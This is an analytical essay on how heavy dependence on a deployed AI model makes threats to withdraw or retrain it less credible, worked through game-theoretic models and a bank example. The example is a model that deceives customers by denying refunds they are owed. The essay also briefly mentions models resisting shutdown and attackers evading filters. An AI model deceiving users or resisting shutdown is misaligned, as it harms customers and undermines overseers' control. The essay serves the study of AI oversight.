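# How the rising cost of withdrawing a widely used AI model weakens the threat to withdraw it

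## Sanctions on an AI model and what makes them credible

The developer of an AI model can change it after release, limit who may use it, or take it off the market. Large customers, regulators and courts have some of the same powers. Using these powers stops a harm already under way, and the threat of using them should also make developers and users, and perhaps the model, more careful beforehand. But if enough work comes to depend on a model, removing it may do more harm than tolerating its misbehaviour. People may then stop believing the threat to remove it, even though the power to do so remains.

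In early 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant running on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. Some banks' assistants now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Evident's *Sticker shock* describes one at Starling Bank that transfers money from the chat, and plans at Brazil's Nubank for agents that renegotiate debts from start to finish. Suppose a bank has handed most of its customer service to a language model, and its auditors find that the model deceives customers. When customers ask about a fee that the bank would refund, the model tells some of them that no refund exists. Most of the staff who used to answer such questions have left, and somebody now has to decide whether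 to switch the model off.

A sanction is a penalty imposed on a party for breaking a rule. For AI models it mainly means retraining, restriction or withdrawal. The overseer is whoever can impose the sanction, whether the developer, a large customer such as the bank, a regulator or a court. Withdrawal means ending a model's use, temporarily or permanently, for some or all users. Retraining means training the model further to change its behaviour, or replacing it with an earlier or corrected version. Embedding is how far people have built work, software and services around the model. At the bank it shows in the staff who have left, the software that passes the model's decisions to the payments system, and the customers who no longer know any other way to reach the bank. The cost of withdrawal is everything that users, the developer and third parties lose because the model is withdrawn.

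The same act can be both a repair and a sanction. Retraining the bank's model would protect customers even if nobody minded the retraining. A sanction can restrain only a party that anticipates it. Developers and the companies that buy from them can anticipate sanctions, but researchers dispute whether AI models do.

### What an overseer can do

Switching the model off is only the most drastic choice. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They sorted the measures into five groups, running roughly from mild to severe:

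- Restrictions on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list.
- Limits on frequency. The developer caps the number of prompts, of automated calls, of end users, or of applications that run on the model.
- Restrictions on capabilities. The developer filters outputs, shortens the stretch of text that the model can take into account, limits how far it may act on its own, or tries to train a dangerous ability out of it.
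- Restrictions on uses. The developer bars high-stakes applications, offers only narrower versions, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown. The developer pulls the model from the market, powers down the machines that run it, destroys it, or keeps it off the market until an independent review approves its return.

Retraining comes under both capabilities and what O'Brien and colleagues call remediation, which means fixing the root of the problem rather than containing its spread. Rollback to an earlier version comes under shutdown, because a developer that pulls its current model can often offer the previous one, unless it may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the underlying ability. A retrained model that passes the bank's tests might therefore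 still be able to deceive.

The mild measures are attractive to the bank. It could send questions about fees to the few people left who can answer them instead of to the model. That works if the model deceives only about fees. If the auditors cannot tell where else it deceives, only retraining or withdrawing it would fix the whole problem. Retraining takes time, and the bank would still need some way to answer customers in the meantime.

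Developers can also combine measures in ways that spare dependent customers. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer reduces the number of prompts users can send each hour but exempts safety-critical customers such as emergency services and energy companies. In another, an automatic limit cuts off most users of a malfunctioning model, but exempt customers keep receiving corrupted answers until staff shut it down completely. Such exemptions are sensible in an emergency, but they also mean that the customers who have built most around a model are the last to lose it.

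O'Brien and colleagues predicted that as more people adopt AI models, and for more sensitive work, customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators will press developers not to restrict them. A shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, within three days, before many people had come to depend on either. These cases suggest that companies readily withdraw a model when few people depend on it, but they don't show what a company would do once many people do.

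### Threats that nobody would carry out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. A shop that threatens to cut its prices if a rival does would want to do so even without having made the threat. A driver who threatens to ram any car that fails to give way would not want to do it, before or after the offence. His threat works only if the other driver believes it, and the other driver has good reason not to. Here, a credible threat is one that its maker would still find worth carrying out after the violation.

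A two-step game, with invented figures in millions, makes this precise. The developer, which supplies the bank's model, moves first. It either tests the model properly for deception or skips the tests and saves 2. If it skips them, the model deceives customers and the bank finds out. The bank then either keeps the model, which costs it 3 in complaints and compensation, or withdraws it. Withdrawing it costs the bank 10, since it must hire and train people while the queues grow, and costs the developer a contract worth 5.

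| What happens | Developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests properly | 0 | 0 |
| Developer skips tests, bank keeps the model | +2 | −3 |
| Developer skips tests, bank withdraws the model | −3 | −10 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is the bank's. If the model is deceptive, the bank loses 3 by keeping it and 10 by withdrawing it, so it keeps it. The developer can work this out in advance, so it skips the tests and gains 2 rather than nothing. In the bank's first month with the model, however, the old staff are still at their desks and the bank would lose only 1 by withdrawing. It would therefore withdraw a deceptive model, and the developer would lose 3 by skipping the tests, so it runs them. The two cases differ only in the bank's loss from withdrawing, since its contractual rights and the developer's potential loss are the same in both.

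Suppose the bank announces, at the higher cost, that it will withdraw any model that deceives, and the developer believes it and tests. Neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, because the bank never has to carry out its threat. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. In 1965, as Econlib recounts, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The bank's threat does not meet this standard. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared, calls such threats "empty".

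The two-step game leaves out future dealings, though. Gul (1997) points out in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* that repeated dealings let people make threats that would not be credible in a single encounter. A regulator that expects to face twenty developers may accept a painful withdrawal now so that the other nineteen believe its threats. Selten was troubled by a case in which strict logic rules this out. A chain store has branches in several towns and faces a possible competitor in each. Starting a price war against the first few seems an obvious way to deter the rest. But in the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will not fight there. Knowing that, it gains nothing by fighting in the town before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. *The Chain Store Paradox* treats this conflict between plausible behaviour and strict logic as a sign that a theory of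 human strategy needs to allow for limited rationality. The two-step game therefore fits a bank with a single supplier better than a regulator with many cases ahead of it, which it probably makes look weaker than it is.

Schelling also noticed that small threats can succeed where a large one fails. A donor country's threat to end all foreign aid may not be believable, because carrying it out would obviously hurt both sides. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe. Milder measures against a model have the same advantage. Barring it from one kind of question does the bank little harm, so the developer has reason to expect the bank to do it. But Schelling's argument requires that both the offence and the punishment can be divided into small parts, and a fault that runs through the whole model may not be divisible.

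He also warned against vagueness. If the contract lets the bank withdraw the model for "serious" deception but does not define the word, both sides have a motive after a deception to agree that it was not serious.

### Policies that are best to announce and costly to keep

Governments face the same problem with policies that are not threats. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard treatment of the problem, gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are built, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to announce is no longer the best one when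 the time comes to carry it out.

Their formal argument needs only two periods. Let S be the value to society, π₂ the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, which depends on policy through the functions X₁ and X₂. A government that waits until the second period and then does what is best chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

It weighs everything the policy will do from then on. The best plan made in advance has one more term on the left-hand side:

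(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor outside the square brackets measures how much people's earlier behaviour responds to the policy they expect later. By the second period, policy can no longer change that behaviour, so the government drops the term. In the case of sanctions, the dropped term is the deterrent effect. By the time the bank's managers decide whether to withdraw their deceptive model, the developer has already skipped the tests, and withdrawing the model cannot change that.

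Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when a government considers the whole future and calculates correctly. Nothing makes later decision-makers take into account how the expectation of their choices affected what people did earlier. The managers at the bank may likewise be careful and honest and still keep the model.

The two-step game took the cost of withdrawal as given. In the flood plain example, the builders themselves create the cost of the government's refusal, and each new house makes that refusal harder to believe. Companies that build their services around a model weaken the overseer's threat in much the same way, whether or not they intend to.

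Inconsistency is not inevitable, as Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, illustrates. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet they observe that few people would seriously propose abolishing patents for that reason. Patent law holds later governments to a promise that each would be tempted to break. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the flood example to explain the general idea that a rule binds policymakers in advance. Such a rule can forbid all flood relief or prescribe different responses to different circumstances.

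### Costly and impossible

A technology is usually deeply embedded before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was still open to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, changing the car meant changing many other technologies that had developed alongside it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to generative AI, where many risks have become apparent only after wide deployment.

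Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought impossible. Croy argues that ignorance is seldom total. The makers of an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than the makers of a car in 1908. A bank that installs a language model today is closer to the 1990 carmakers, since it knows that such models sometimes mislead people.

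The dilemma is broader than the problem of credible sanctions. It depends on ignorance and does not require anyone to anticipate anything. Exhaust fumes, for example, build up whatever drivers expect of the law. The threat to withdraw a model, by contrast, can fail even when everyone knows exactly what the model does wrong, because the developer foresees that the overseer will tolerate the fault.

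Collingridge described the attempt to control a technology, at whatever stage, as "difficult, and not rarely impossible". For sanctions, it is important to distinguish the difficult from the impossible. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction between path dependence, in which past choices make a later option more expensive, and lock-in, in which they make it impossible. An overseer cannot impose a sanction if it has lost control of the model. A developer loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. O'Brien and colleagues regard most of their measures as unenforceable in that case. A developer would also lose control if thieves copied its model or if the model was able to resist being shut down.

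The bank's managers, by contrast, could switch their model off in an afternoon, but they won't, because the queues would start the next morning. The difference between being unable and being unwilling to withdraw a model is less clear when the losses would be terrible, as in a hospital that has nobody left to do the model's work, where no decent manager would switch it off. Even there, the obstacle is the harm that withdrawal would cause, and a substitute, either another model or people who could do the work acceptably well, would reduce that harm. A substitute would not restore control to a developer whose model is already running on other people's computers.

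## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that an overseer's reluctance to withdraw a model can undo its threat to do so has five premises:

1. A sanction deters a party only as far as that party expects it.
2. The overseer decides whether to impose the sanction after the violation, on the costs it faces then.
3. The cost of withdrawal rises with embedding.
4. The benefit of withdrawal does not rise as fast.
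5. The party to be deterred can see this.

If all five premises hold and the model becomes embedded enough, that party stops expecting withdrawal. The threat then no longer restrains it, even though the overseer could still switch the model off.

Existing writing on loss of control over AI covers parts of this argument. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet increasingly struggle to intervene because it has no workable alternative. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) distinguish between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They take this distinction from the *International AI Safety Report*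 (2025), a review of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An overseer that tolerates a flaw in a model because it depends on that model is closer to the passive case.

### When a threat deters and when an overseer acts

The first premise comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Suppose a violation, such as skipping the tests for deception, is worth g to the developer. Let p be the chance that the overseer detects it, q the chance that the overseer then acts, and L the developer's loss if it does. A developer that cares only about its average gains and losses is deterred when

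p·q·L ≥ g.

The overseer makes its own comparison once it has detected the violation. It withdraws the model if the benefit B is at least as great as the cost of withdrawal C, where

B = πH + R.

Here π is the chance that the flaw is serious, H is the harm that withdrawal would prevent if it is, and R is the value of keeping later threats believable. At the bank, π might be the auditors' estimate of the chance that the deception extends well beyond fees, and H the compensation and lost business that would follow. R is whatever the bank gains if its next supplier takes its warnings seriously. These are the quantities the overseer actually weighs. A bank may count only its own losses, while a regulator should also count the public's.

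In the two-step game of the previous section, q could only be 0 or 1, because the developer knew exactly what the bank would lose either way. Outsiders usually know less than that, so q lies somewhere in between. Suppose that the overseer detects half of all violations (p = 0.5), that the developer would lose $100 million from a withdrawal, and that skipping the tests saves it $10 million. The threat then works only if q is at least 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. Suppose also that the developer thinks B could lie anywhere from 0 to $5 billion, with equal chance. With C in billions of dollars, the chance that B is at least as large as C is

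q = 1 − C/5.

This falls to 0.2 when C reaches 4. Once withdrawing the model would cost more than $4 billion, the developer skips the tests. The same figures give the largest gain that the threat can deter at each cost of withdrawal.

| Cost of withdrawal ($ billion) | Chance that the overseer acts | Largest gain deterred ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10 |
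| 4.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The threat therefore weakens gradually, failing first against the most profitable violations. At a withdrawal cost of $4.5 billion, it would still deter developers that could save only $4 million by skipping the tests. Better detection can delay the failure. If the overseer caught every violation, q would need to be only 0.1, and the developer would keep testing until C reached $4.5 billion. At $5 billion, though, no amount of auditing would help, because the overseer would find the flaw and leave the model running.

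Becker instead looked for the combination of enforcement spending and punishment that would minimise society's total loss, including the cost of carrying out punishments. But in his model punishment follows conviction. An overseer that has found a violation by a widely used model still has to decide whether to punish it, and q is the developer's guess about that decision.

### Why harsher threats may not help

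An overseer that doubts its own resolve might try to make up for a low q with a higher L, by threatening to suspend the model for a year instead of a month. Similarly, a government that can choose the size of a fine and the chance of imposing it independently may do best to check rarely and fine as heavily as it can. But Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that this can fail when the two are linked. If courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so imposing the maximum penalty for everything may encourage crime. He concluded that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

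With withdrawal, the link runs through cost instead of doubt. Suppose the overseer threatens to suspend the model for s months, at a cost of k billion dollars a month, so that C = ks. The developer's loss also grows in proportion to s. If the developer has the same beliefs about B as before, then q = 1 − ks/5, and its expected loss is proportional to

p·s(1 − ks/5).

A longer suspension would hurt the developer more, but the overseer is less likely to impose it. Deterrence is greatest when the derivative of s(1 − ks/5), which is 1 − 2ks/5, equals zero, so the best length is s = 2.5/k. At that length the overseer acts half the time, and p times s(1 − ks/5) equals 1.25p/k.

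If a suspension costs $0.5 billion a month, the most effective threat is a five-month suspension. Threatening nine months deters about a third as much, and threatening ten months deters nobody. If the monthly cost rises tenfold to $5 billion, the most effective threat is a suspension of half a month, and the most deterrence the overseer can achieve with any length of suspension is a tenth of what it was.

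This result assumes that B does not depend on s. That is reasonable if the developer needs a fixed time to repair the model and any suspension beyond that is only punishment. But if nobody can repair the flaw, each further month without the model prevents further harm. Suppose then that B = bs, and that the developer thinks the monthly benefit b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. The overseer acts if b is at least k, however long the suspension. As long as k is below m, q = 1 − k/m, and doubling the length of the suspension doubles the deterrence. Once k reaches m, q is zero and the threat does not deter, whatever the length.

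The calculation also assumes that the same act causes both the developer's loss and everyone else's. A fine takes money from the developer without interrupting anyone's service, so an overseer can increase the fine without raising C.

A low q may weaken the threat even more than p·q·L implies. In that product, halving the chance of punishment has the same effect as halving the punishment. But Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the chance than to a change in the punishment, though as far as he could tell, none of the prominent theories explained why. If the view is right and applies to companies as well, an overseer that tolerates more violations cannot compensate by raising the penalty in proportion.

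### What makes withdrawal expensive

The third premise is usually true, but the number of people who use a model is a poor guide to the cost of withdrawing it. Later measurements of actual outages and withdrawals can test this. Two banks might use the same model for the same number of conversations. One has kept a trained team and tries out a second supplier's model every month. The other has done neither. Withdrawal would inconvenience the first bank but cause a crisis at the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that independent fallback systems, people who retain their expertise, and tested changeover procedures all reduce the cost of interruption.

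The cost of withdrawal can also keep rising after a bank stops giving the model new work. Former staff forget the procedures or retire, and the bank introduces products that no human employee has ever had to explain to a customer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people who lose the knowledge, resources or organisational capacity to work without a system may also lose the ability to change their minds about it. Withdrawal could then become much more expensive even though the number of conversations has stayed the same.

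The economics of AI models may add to this. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that developing a model takes a large investment but answering each query costs little, so the average cost per user falls as a developer adds users. That favours large suppliers. If a few of them serve most of the market, the customers of a withdrawn model will all look for a substitute at once, and the remaining suppliers may not have the capacity to serve them.

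### Whether the harm grows as fast as the cost

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. As a model becomes more widely embedded, withdrawing it does more harm, but so does keeping it if it is deceptive or flawed. A deceptive model can mislead far more people if every bank uses it than if only one does. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a security flaw in a dominant model, which could expose many financial institutions and government agencies to coordinated attacks or failures.

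Leaving reputation aside for now, the overseer acts if πH ≥ C, or equivalently if

π ≥ C/H.

The ratio C/H is the lowest probability of serious harm that would justify withdrawal. Suppose that withdrawing the bank's model costs $10 million and that serious deception would cost $50 million. A 20% chance of serious deception is then enough to justify withdrawal. If the bank doubles its customers and both figures double, the threshold is still 20%. The fourth premise holds only if C grows faster than H as the model becomes more embedded.

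How harm grows relative to the cost of withdrawal depends on the flaw. Wrong answers about fees do harm roughly in proportion to the number of questions, whereas the cost of withdrawal can rise faster than that as substitutes disappear. If the harm doubles while the cost triples, the bank needs a 30% chance of serious deception, instead of 20%, to justify withdrawal. With a security flaw, an attacker who gets into one bank may be able to use the same method on the next. If the harm quadruples while the cost only doubles, a 10% chance is enough, and embedding has strengthened the case for withdrawal. If a flaw lets a few malicious people obtain instructions for a weapon, one success might do as much harm when the model has a million users as when it has a hundred million, so C rises while H changes little. But H may be so large that even a small probability justifies withdrawal at any number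 of users.

Even if harm grows in exact proportion to the cost of withdrawal, the threat can weaken somewhat, because the value of being believed later (R) need not grow with them. The probability of serious deception needed to justify withdrawal is (C − R)/H. If R is $5 million in the bank's case, the bank needs a probability of 10%. If the cost and the harm are ten times larger but R is unchanged, it needs 19%. This effect disappears if R grows too, as it might when the whole industry is watching how the overseer treats its biggest supplier.

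Someone who defends the fourth premise can reply that the overseer gives the harm from leaving the model in use too little weight compared with the cost of withdrawing it. The cost is certain and immediate, and it falls on people who know they are affected, such as the customers in the queue, while the harm is uncertain, comes later, and falls on people nobody can yet name. If a 20% chance of serious deception would justify acting, an official who gives the harm only a third of its proper weight will wait for a 60% chance, and one who gives it a fifth will wait for certainty.

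The reply is probably right about many officials and managers, but the premise requires their bias against counting harm to grow as a model becomes more embedded. If they underweight harm by the same amount whether a model has few users or many, they are too slow to withdraw models in general, and embedding does not make them slower. The bias may well grow, because customers who depend on a model can organise once there are enough of them, and the developer knows how to reach them, while future victims have no such organiser. The pressure on developers that O'Brien and colleagues predicted would have this effect.

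The reply fails when the harm is already visible. Once customers have lost their savings and told a newspaper, the harm also has identifiable victims, and the official who keeps the model running risks being blamed for the next one. The reply also fails when the harm is so large that underweighting it makes no practical difference. If withdrawal costs $4 billion and the possible harm is $4 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that harm justifies withdrawal. An official who gives the harm a tenth of its weight still needs only a one-in-a-hundred chance to act.

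In one such scenario, invented for *Deployment corrections*, attackers learn to get around a model's filters, and the model produces dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it cuts everyone off. Customers whose work is critical to safety fall back on less capable systems or human operators. The scenario is a recommendation, not evidence of what a company would do. It also assumes that the company believes the reports. If most people doubt that a catastrophe is possible, they will give it a small π in their calculations, and the model may stay in use until something changes their minds.

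The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold when a flaw does moderate harm to many people, as the bank's does, and the model's substitutes are disappearing. It is least likely to hold when a flaw could spread from one institution to another and the overseer takes that danger seriously.

### Reputation as a reason to carry out a costly threat

Under the second premise, the overseer decides after the violation, but it can still think about the next violation, so R belongs in its calculation. Selten's chain store had no reason to fight in any town, because everyone could foresee that it would not fight in the last one. Two papers in a 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* found that a very small doubt about the store's motives can give it a reason to fight.

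In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) gave the store N possible competitors, who decide one after another whether to enter its markets. If a competitor stays out, the store gains *a*, which is more than 1. If the competitor enters and the store shares the market, the store gets 0 and the competitor gets *b*, which is between 0 and 1. If the store starts a price war instead, it loses 1 and the competitor gets *b* − 1, which is a loss. An ordinary store would rather share than fight, but the competitors think there is a small chance that this one prefers fighting. In the AI case, the overseer is the store, a developer that skips its tests is a competitor that enters, and withdrawing the model is the price war.

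A store that prefers fighting never shares a market, so if the store shares even once, everyone knows that it is an ordinary store, and all later competitors enter. Sharing saves the store 1 today, but it loses everything it could have gained by keeping them out. With many competitors still to come, an ordinary store does better to fight. The competitors can work this out too, so they stay out, and the store hardly ever has to fight. It sometimes gives in, but only towards the end, when it has little left to protect.

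The initial doubt can be tiny. A competitor stays out if it puts the chance that the store prefers fighting above bⁿ, where n is the number of encounters left, including its own. If b is one half, b¹⁰ is 1/1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep it out when more than ten encounters remain.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result for a store that would always earn less from a price war than from sharing the market. Its competitors believe there is a small chance that the store follows a rule of fighting everyone. The paper also limits how many competitors would challenge a store that did always fight. In one example, every competitor could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would earn by entering unopposed. If competitors initially put the chance that the store follows the rule at about one in a thousand,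 at most four will challenge it, however many markets it has. If they put the chance at one in a million, at most nine will.

A developer might have such doubts about an overseer for several reasons. Milgrom and Roberts observe that an organisation is made up of many people with their own preferences, so it may not decide as a single calculating person would. It may also have committed itself in advance, or be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see. A regulator's director, for example, might be willing to withdraw a deceptive model on principle, however long the resulting queues. Developers that cannot rule this out have a reason to test their models, which gives even a director without such principles a reason to act as if she had them.

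How much cost this can justify depends on how much the overseer cares about the future. Let ρ be the weight that it gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. Kreps and Wilson found that an ordinary store gives in to the first challenge if ρ is below 1/(a + 1). This is the same as

aρ/(1 − ρ) < 1,

which means that everything the store could gain from all later encounters, even if they went on forever, is worth less than the cost of one fight. Similarly, if a believable threat is worth v a year to an overseer, R can be at most vρ/(1 − ρ). With v at $0.2 billion and ρ at 0.9, that is $1.8 billion. If ρ is only 0.5, as it might be for an official who expects to leave soon, it is $0.2 billion.

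In the earlier example, deterrence failed once withdrawal cost more than $4 billion. If the developer's range for B, from 0 to $5 billion, left out reputation, and the developer knows R, this limit rises by R, to $5.8 billion for the patient overseer and $4.2 billion for the impatient one. Withdrawing a model that becomes embedded enough will still cost more than the limit.

R may also be small when C is large. Milgrom and Roberts found that the more often a reputation can be used, the more valuable it is and the more it is worth giving up to keep it. If three developers supply nearly everyone, even a regulator will have few later cases in which to use its reputation.

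The later cases also have to resemble the earlier ones. In both papers, the store's cost of fighting is the same in every market. A regulator that withdraws a little-used chatbot gives developers little reason to think it would withdraw a model on which half the country's banks depend. If embedding is still increasing, developers may even foresee a year after which no regulator, however strict, would accept the cost of withdrawal. That year would have the same effect as the last town in Selten's story, because a regulator would gain less from protecting its reputation as the year approached.

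Developers have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a store and a single competitor who meet repeatedly, each unsure of the other's motives. The result is a game of chicken in which both may keep losing money in the hope that the other will give in first. When only one side has many encounters ahead of it, the other has little reason to hold out. A regulator is therefore in a stronger position against a small developer it will meet once than against a large one that returns every year with a new model and wants to be known for not backing down.

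Theory alone cannot settle whether an overseer will acquire a reputation for toughness. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the encounters never end and everyone knows the store's motives, there can be an equilibrium in which the store would fight every competitor, so none enters. But there is always another in which it never fights and all of them enter. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist who chose the initial doubt cleverly enough could derive almost any outcome. They also admitted that reputation is so powerful in their model partly because a single concession destroys it. Real overseers can usually present a concession as a special case, which makes conceding less damaging and therefore more tempting.

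### What the developer can see

The last premise concerns beliefs, because the developer acts on its own estimate of q, which may differ from the overseer's real willingness to withdraw the model. The developer can usually estimate the cost of withdrawal well, since it knows how many customers it has, how often they use the model and, in many cases, what they use it for. A regulator would have to ask for much of that information. A customer or a model might see less, so the premise needs a separate defence for each party the threat is supposed to restrain.

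The overseer's benefit from withdrawal, B, is harder for a developer to judge than the cost, and this uncertainty can work in the overseer's favour. In the worked example, where withdrawal cost $4.5 billion, the developer put the chance of a sanction at 0.1 and skipped the tests. If it had thought B could be as high as $10 billion, it would have put the chance at 0.55 and run them. It would have done so even if B were actually $1 billion, in which case the overseer would never have withdrawn the model. Kreps and Wilson make a similar point about companies that build extra capacity to discourage competitors. The appearance that the company would gain by fighting may be what deters them, whether or not it really would.

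A threat can therefore keep deterring developers after the overseer is no longer willing to carry it out, as long as nobody tests it. Once the overseer finds a serious violation and tolerates it, every developer has better information and lowers its estimate of q. Developers can also err in the other direction, by underestimating q. A developer that wrongly believes its customers' dependence protects it will skip the tests, and the overseer will then withdraw the model at great expense to everyone, including customers who had assumed the overseer never would.

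## What it costs to withdraw a deployed model

In the example of the bank, withdrawing the deceptive model cost $10 million, most of it in work left undone. Let V be the monthly value of the model's work, f the share of it that people or other software can take over at once, T the number of months until a full substitute is working, and M what the bank spends on setting the substitute up. The bank's own cost is then

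C = V(1 − f)T + M.

Suppose the work is worth $3 million a month and the remaining staff can do a third of it, so the bank loses $2 million a month until a substitute is ready. If hiring and training take four months and cost $2 million, the total cost is 2 × 4 + 2, or $10 million. If a trained team could step in after a week, and the bank had already paid for its training, the cost would be about $0.5 million. Any delay in preparing the substitute adds $2 million a month in undone work, plus what the bank pays for the extra preparation.

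Connecting the bank's software to another model is usually the easy part. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, gives customers one standard interface to hundreds of models and lets them name backups in advance. It is harder to replace what the bank's staff have learned about the old model. They wrote prompts, the model's standing instructions, and adjusted the wording until this model followed them. They connected it to tools, such as the program that issues refunds, and checked that it used them at the right moments. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, a small difference in how a new model handles one step can spoil all the later ones. So the bank has to rerun its tests, and it may discover that they never covered some things the old model happened to do well.

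In regulated work, someone may also have to approve the replacement. Around half of the trusts that run England's public hospitals have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays, according to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, and a replacement may need validation before the service resumes. A hospital would be unwise to skip that validation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis warning model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it and found that it scored 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

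An overseer can avoid almost all of the undone work by keeping the old service running while customers move. When the cloud provider UKCloud collapsed in October 2022, the British government provided £20 million of working capital and agreed to cover some further costs. By the following February the customers, many of them public bodies, had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption. But UKCloud's only problem was that it had run out of money. If an overseer is withdrawing a model because it is deceptive, keeping it running for four months lets the deception continue for that long.

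The developer loses the revenue from the withdrawn model. This may be the largest cost for a developer deciding whether to withdraw its own model. A regulator should count less of it, because money that customers then pay to a rival is not lost to society. The same revenue is also most of L, the loss that is supposed to deter the developer. Good substitutes therefore strengthen the threat, because customers lose little when the model is withdrawn and the developer loses a lot when they switch. Without substitutes, many customers wait and come back when the model does, so the developer loses less and everyone else loses more.

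Finally, some users are attached to a particular model. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes emotional attachment mixed with practical reliance. Users are more likely to grow attached to a companion app than to the bank's fee assistant, and a more capable successor may not console them, as OpenAI found when it retired GPT-4o. Withdrawing the model is a loss to these users, and it also creates political pressure because they are the most likely to campaign against it.

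### Retraining instead of withdrawing

Retraining avoids most of these costs. The bank keeps its contract and its connections, and it can restrict the model while the developer prepares a corrected version. The developer pays for the training but keeps its customers. The bank doesn't need to rehire its former staff unless the repair takes so long that the restrictions begin to disrupt its work. Users who are attached to the model may still object if the new version talks to them differently, and a regulated customer may need new approval.

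The main cost is retesting, because retraining can change behaviour that customers have checked and rely on. A model that has learned not to deny refunds might start promising refunds that the bank doesn't give. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT had become worse at several tasks, including writing code, between versions. In January 2026 a configuration error during a routine model update disrupted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for 46 minutes, with error rates that averaged 18% and peaked at 100%. GitHub (2026) reported that engineers began the repair by undoing the change. Going back to the old version is less attractive if the developer retrained the model because that version deceived people.

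Each customer has to test a retrained model separately. If 10,000 companies use the model and each spends $20,000 on testing, one round of retraining costs them $200 million. So the cost of retraining also rises with embedding, but roughly in proportion to the number of customers. The harm from an ordinary flaw rises in the same way, so the probability of serious harm needed to justify retraining stays about the same however many customers there are. The threat to retrain should therefore remain credible long after the threat to withdraw has lost its credibility, provided retraining removes the flaw.

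### Bans and outages as experiments

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the beginning of April 2023 over its handling of personal data, and let it return about four weeks later. Two teams used the ban to measure what software developers lost. Both took their data from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, and compared the change in Italy with the change over the same period in similar countries, to cancel out anything that affected all the countries equally.

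Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and four after it. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce anything in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. One explanation is that beginners had been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than its help saved them.

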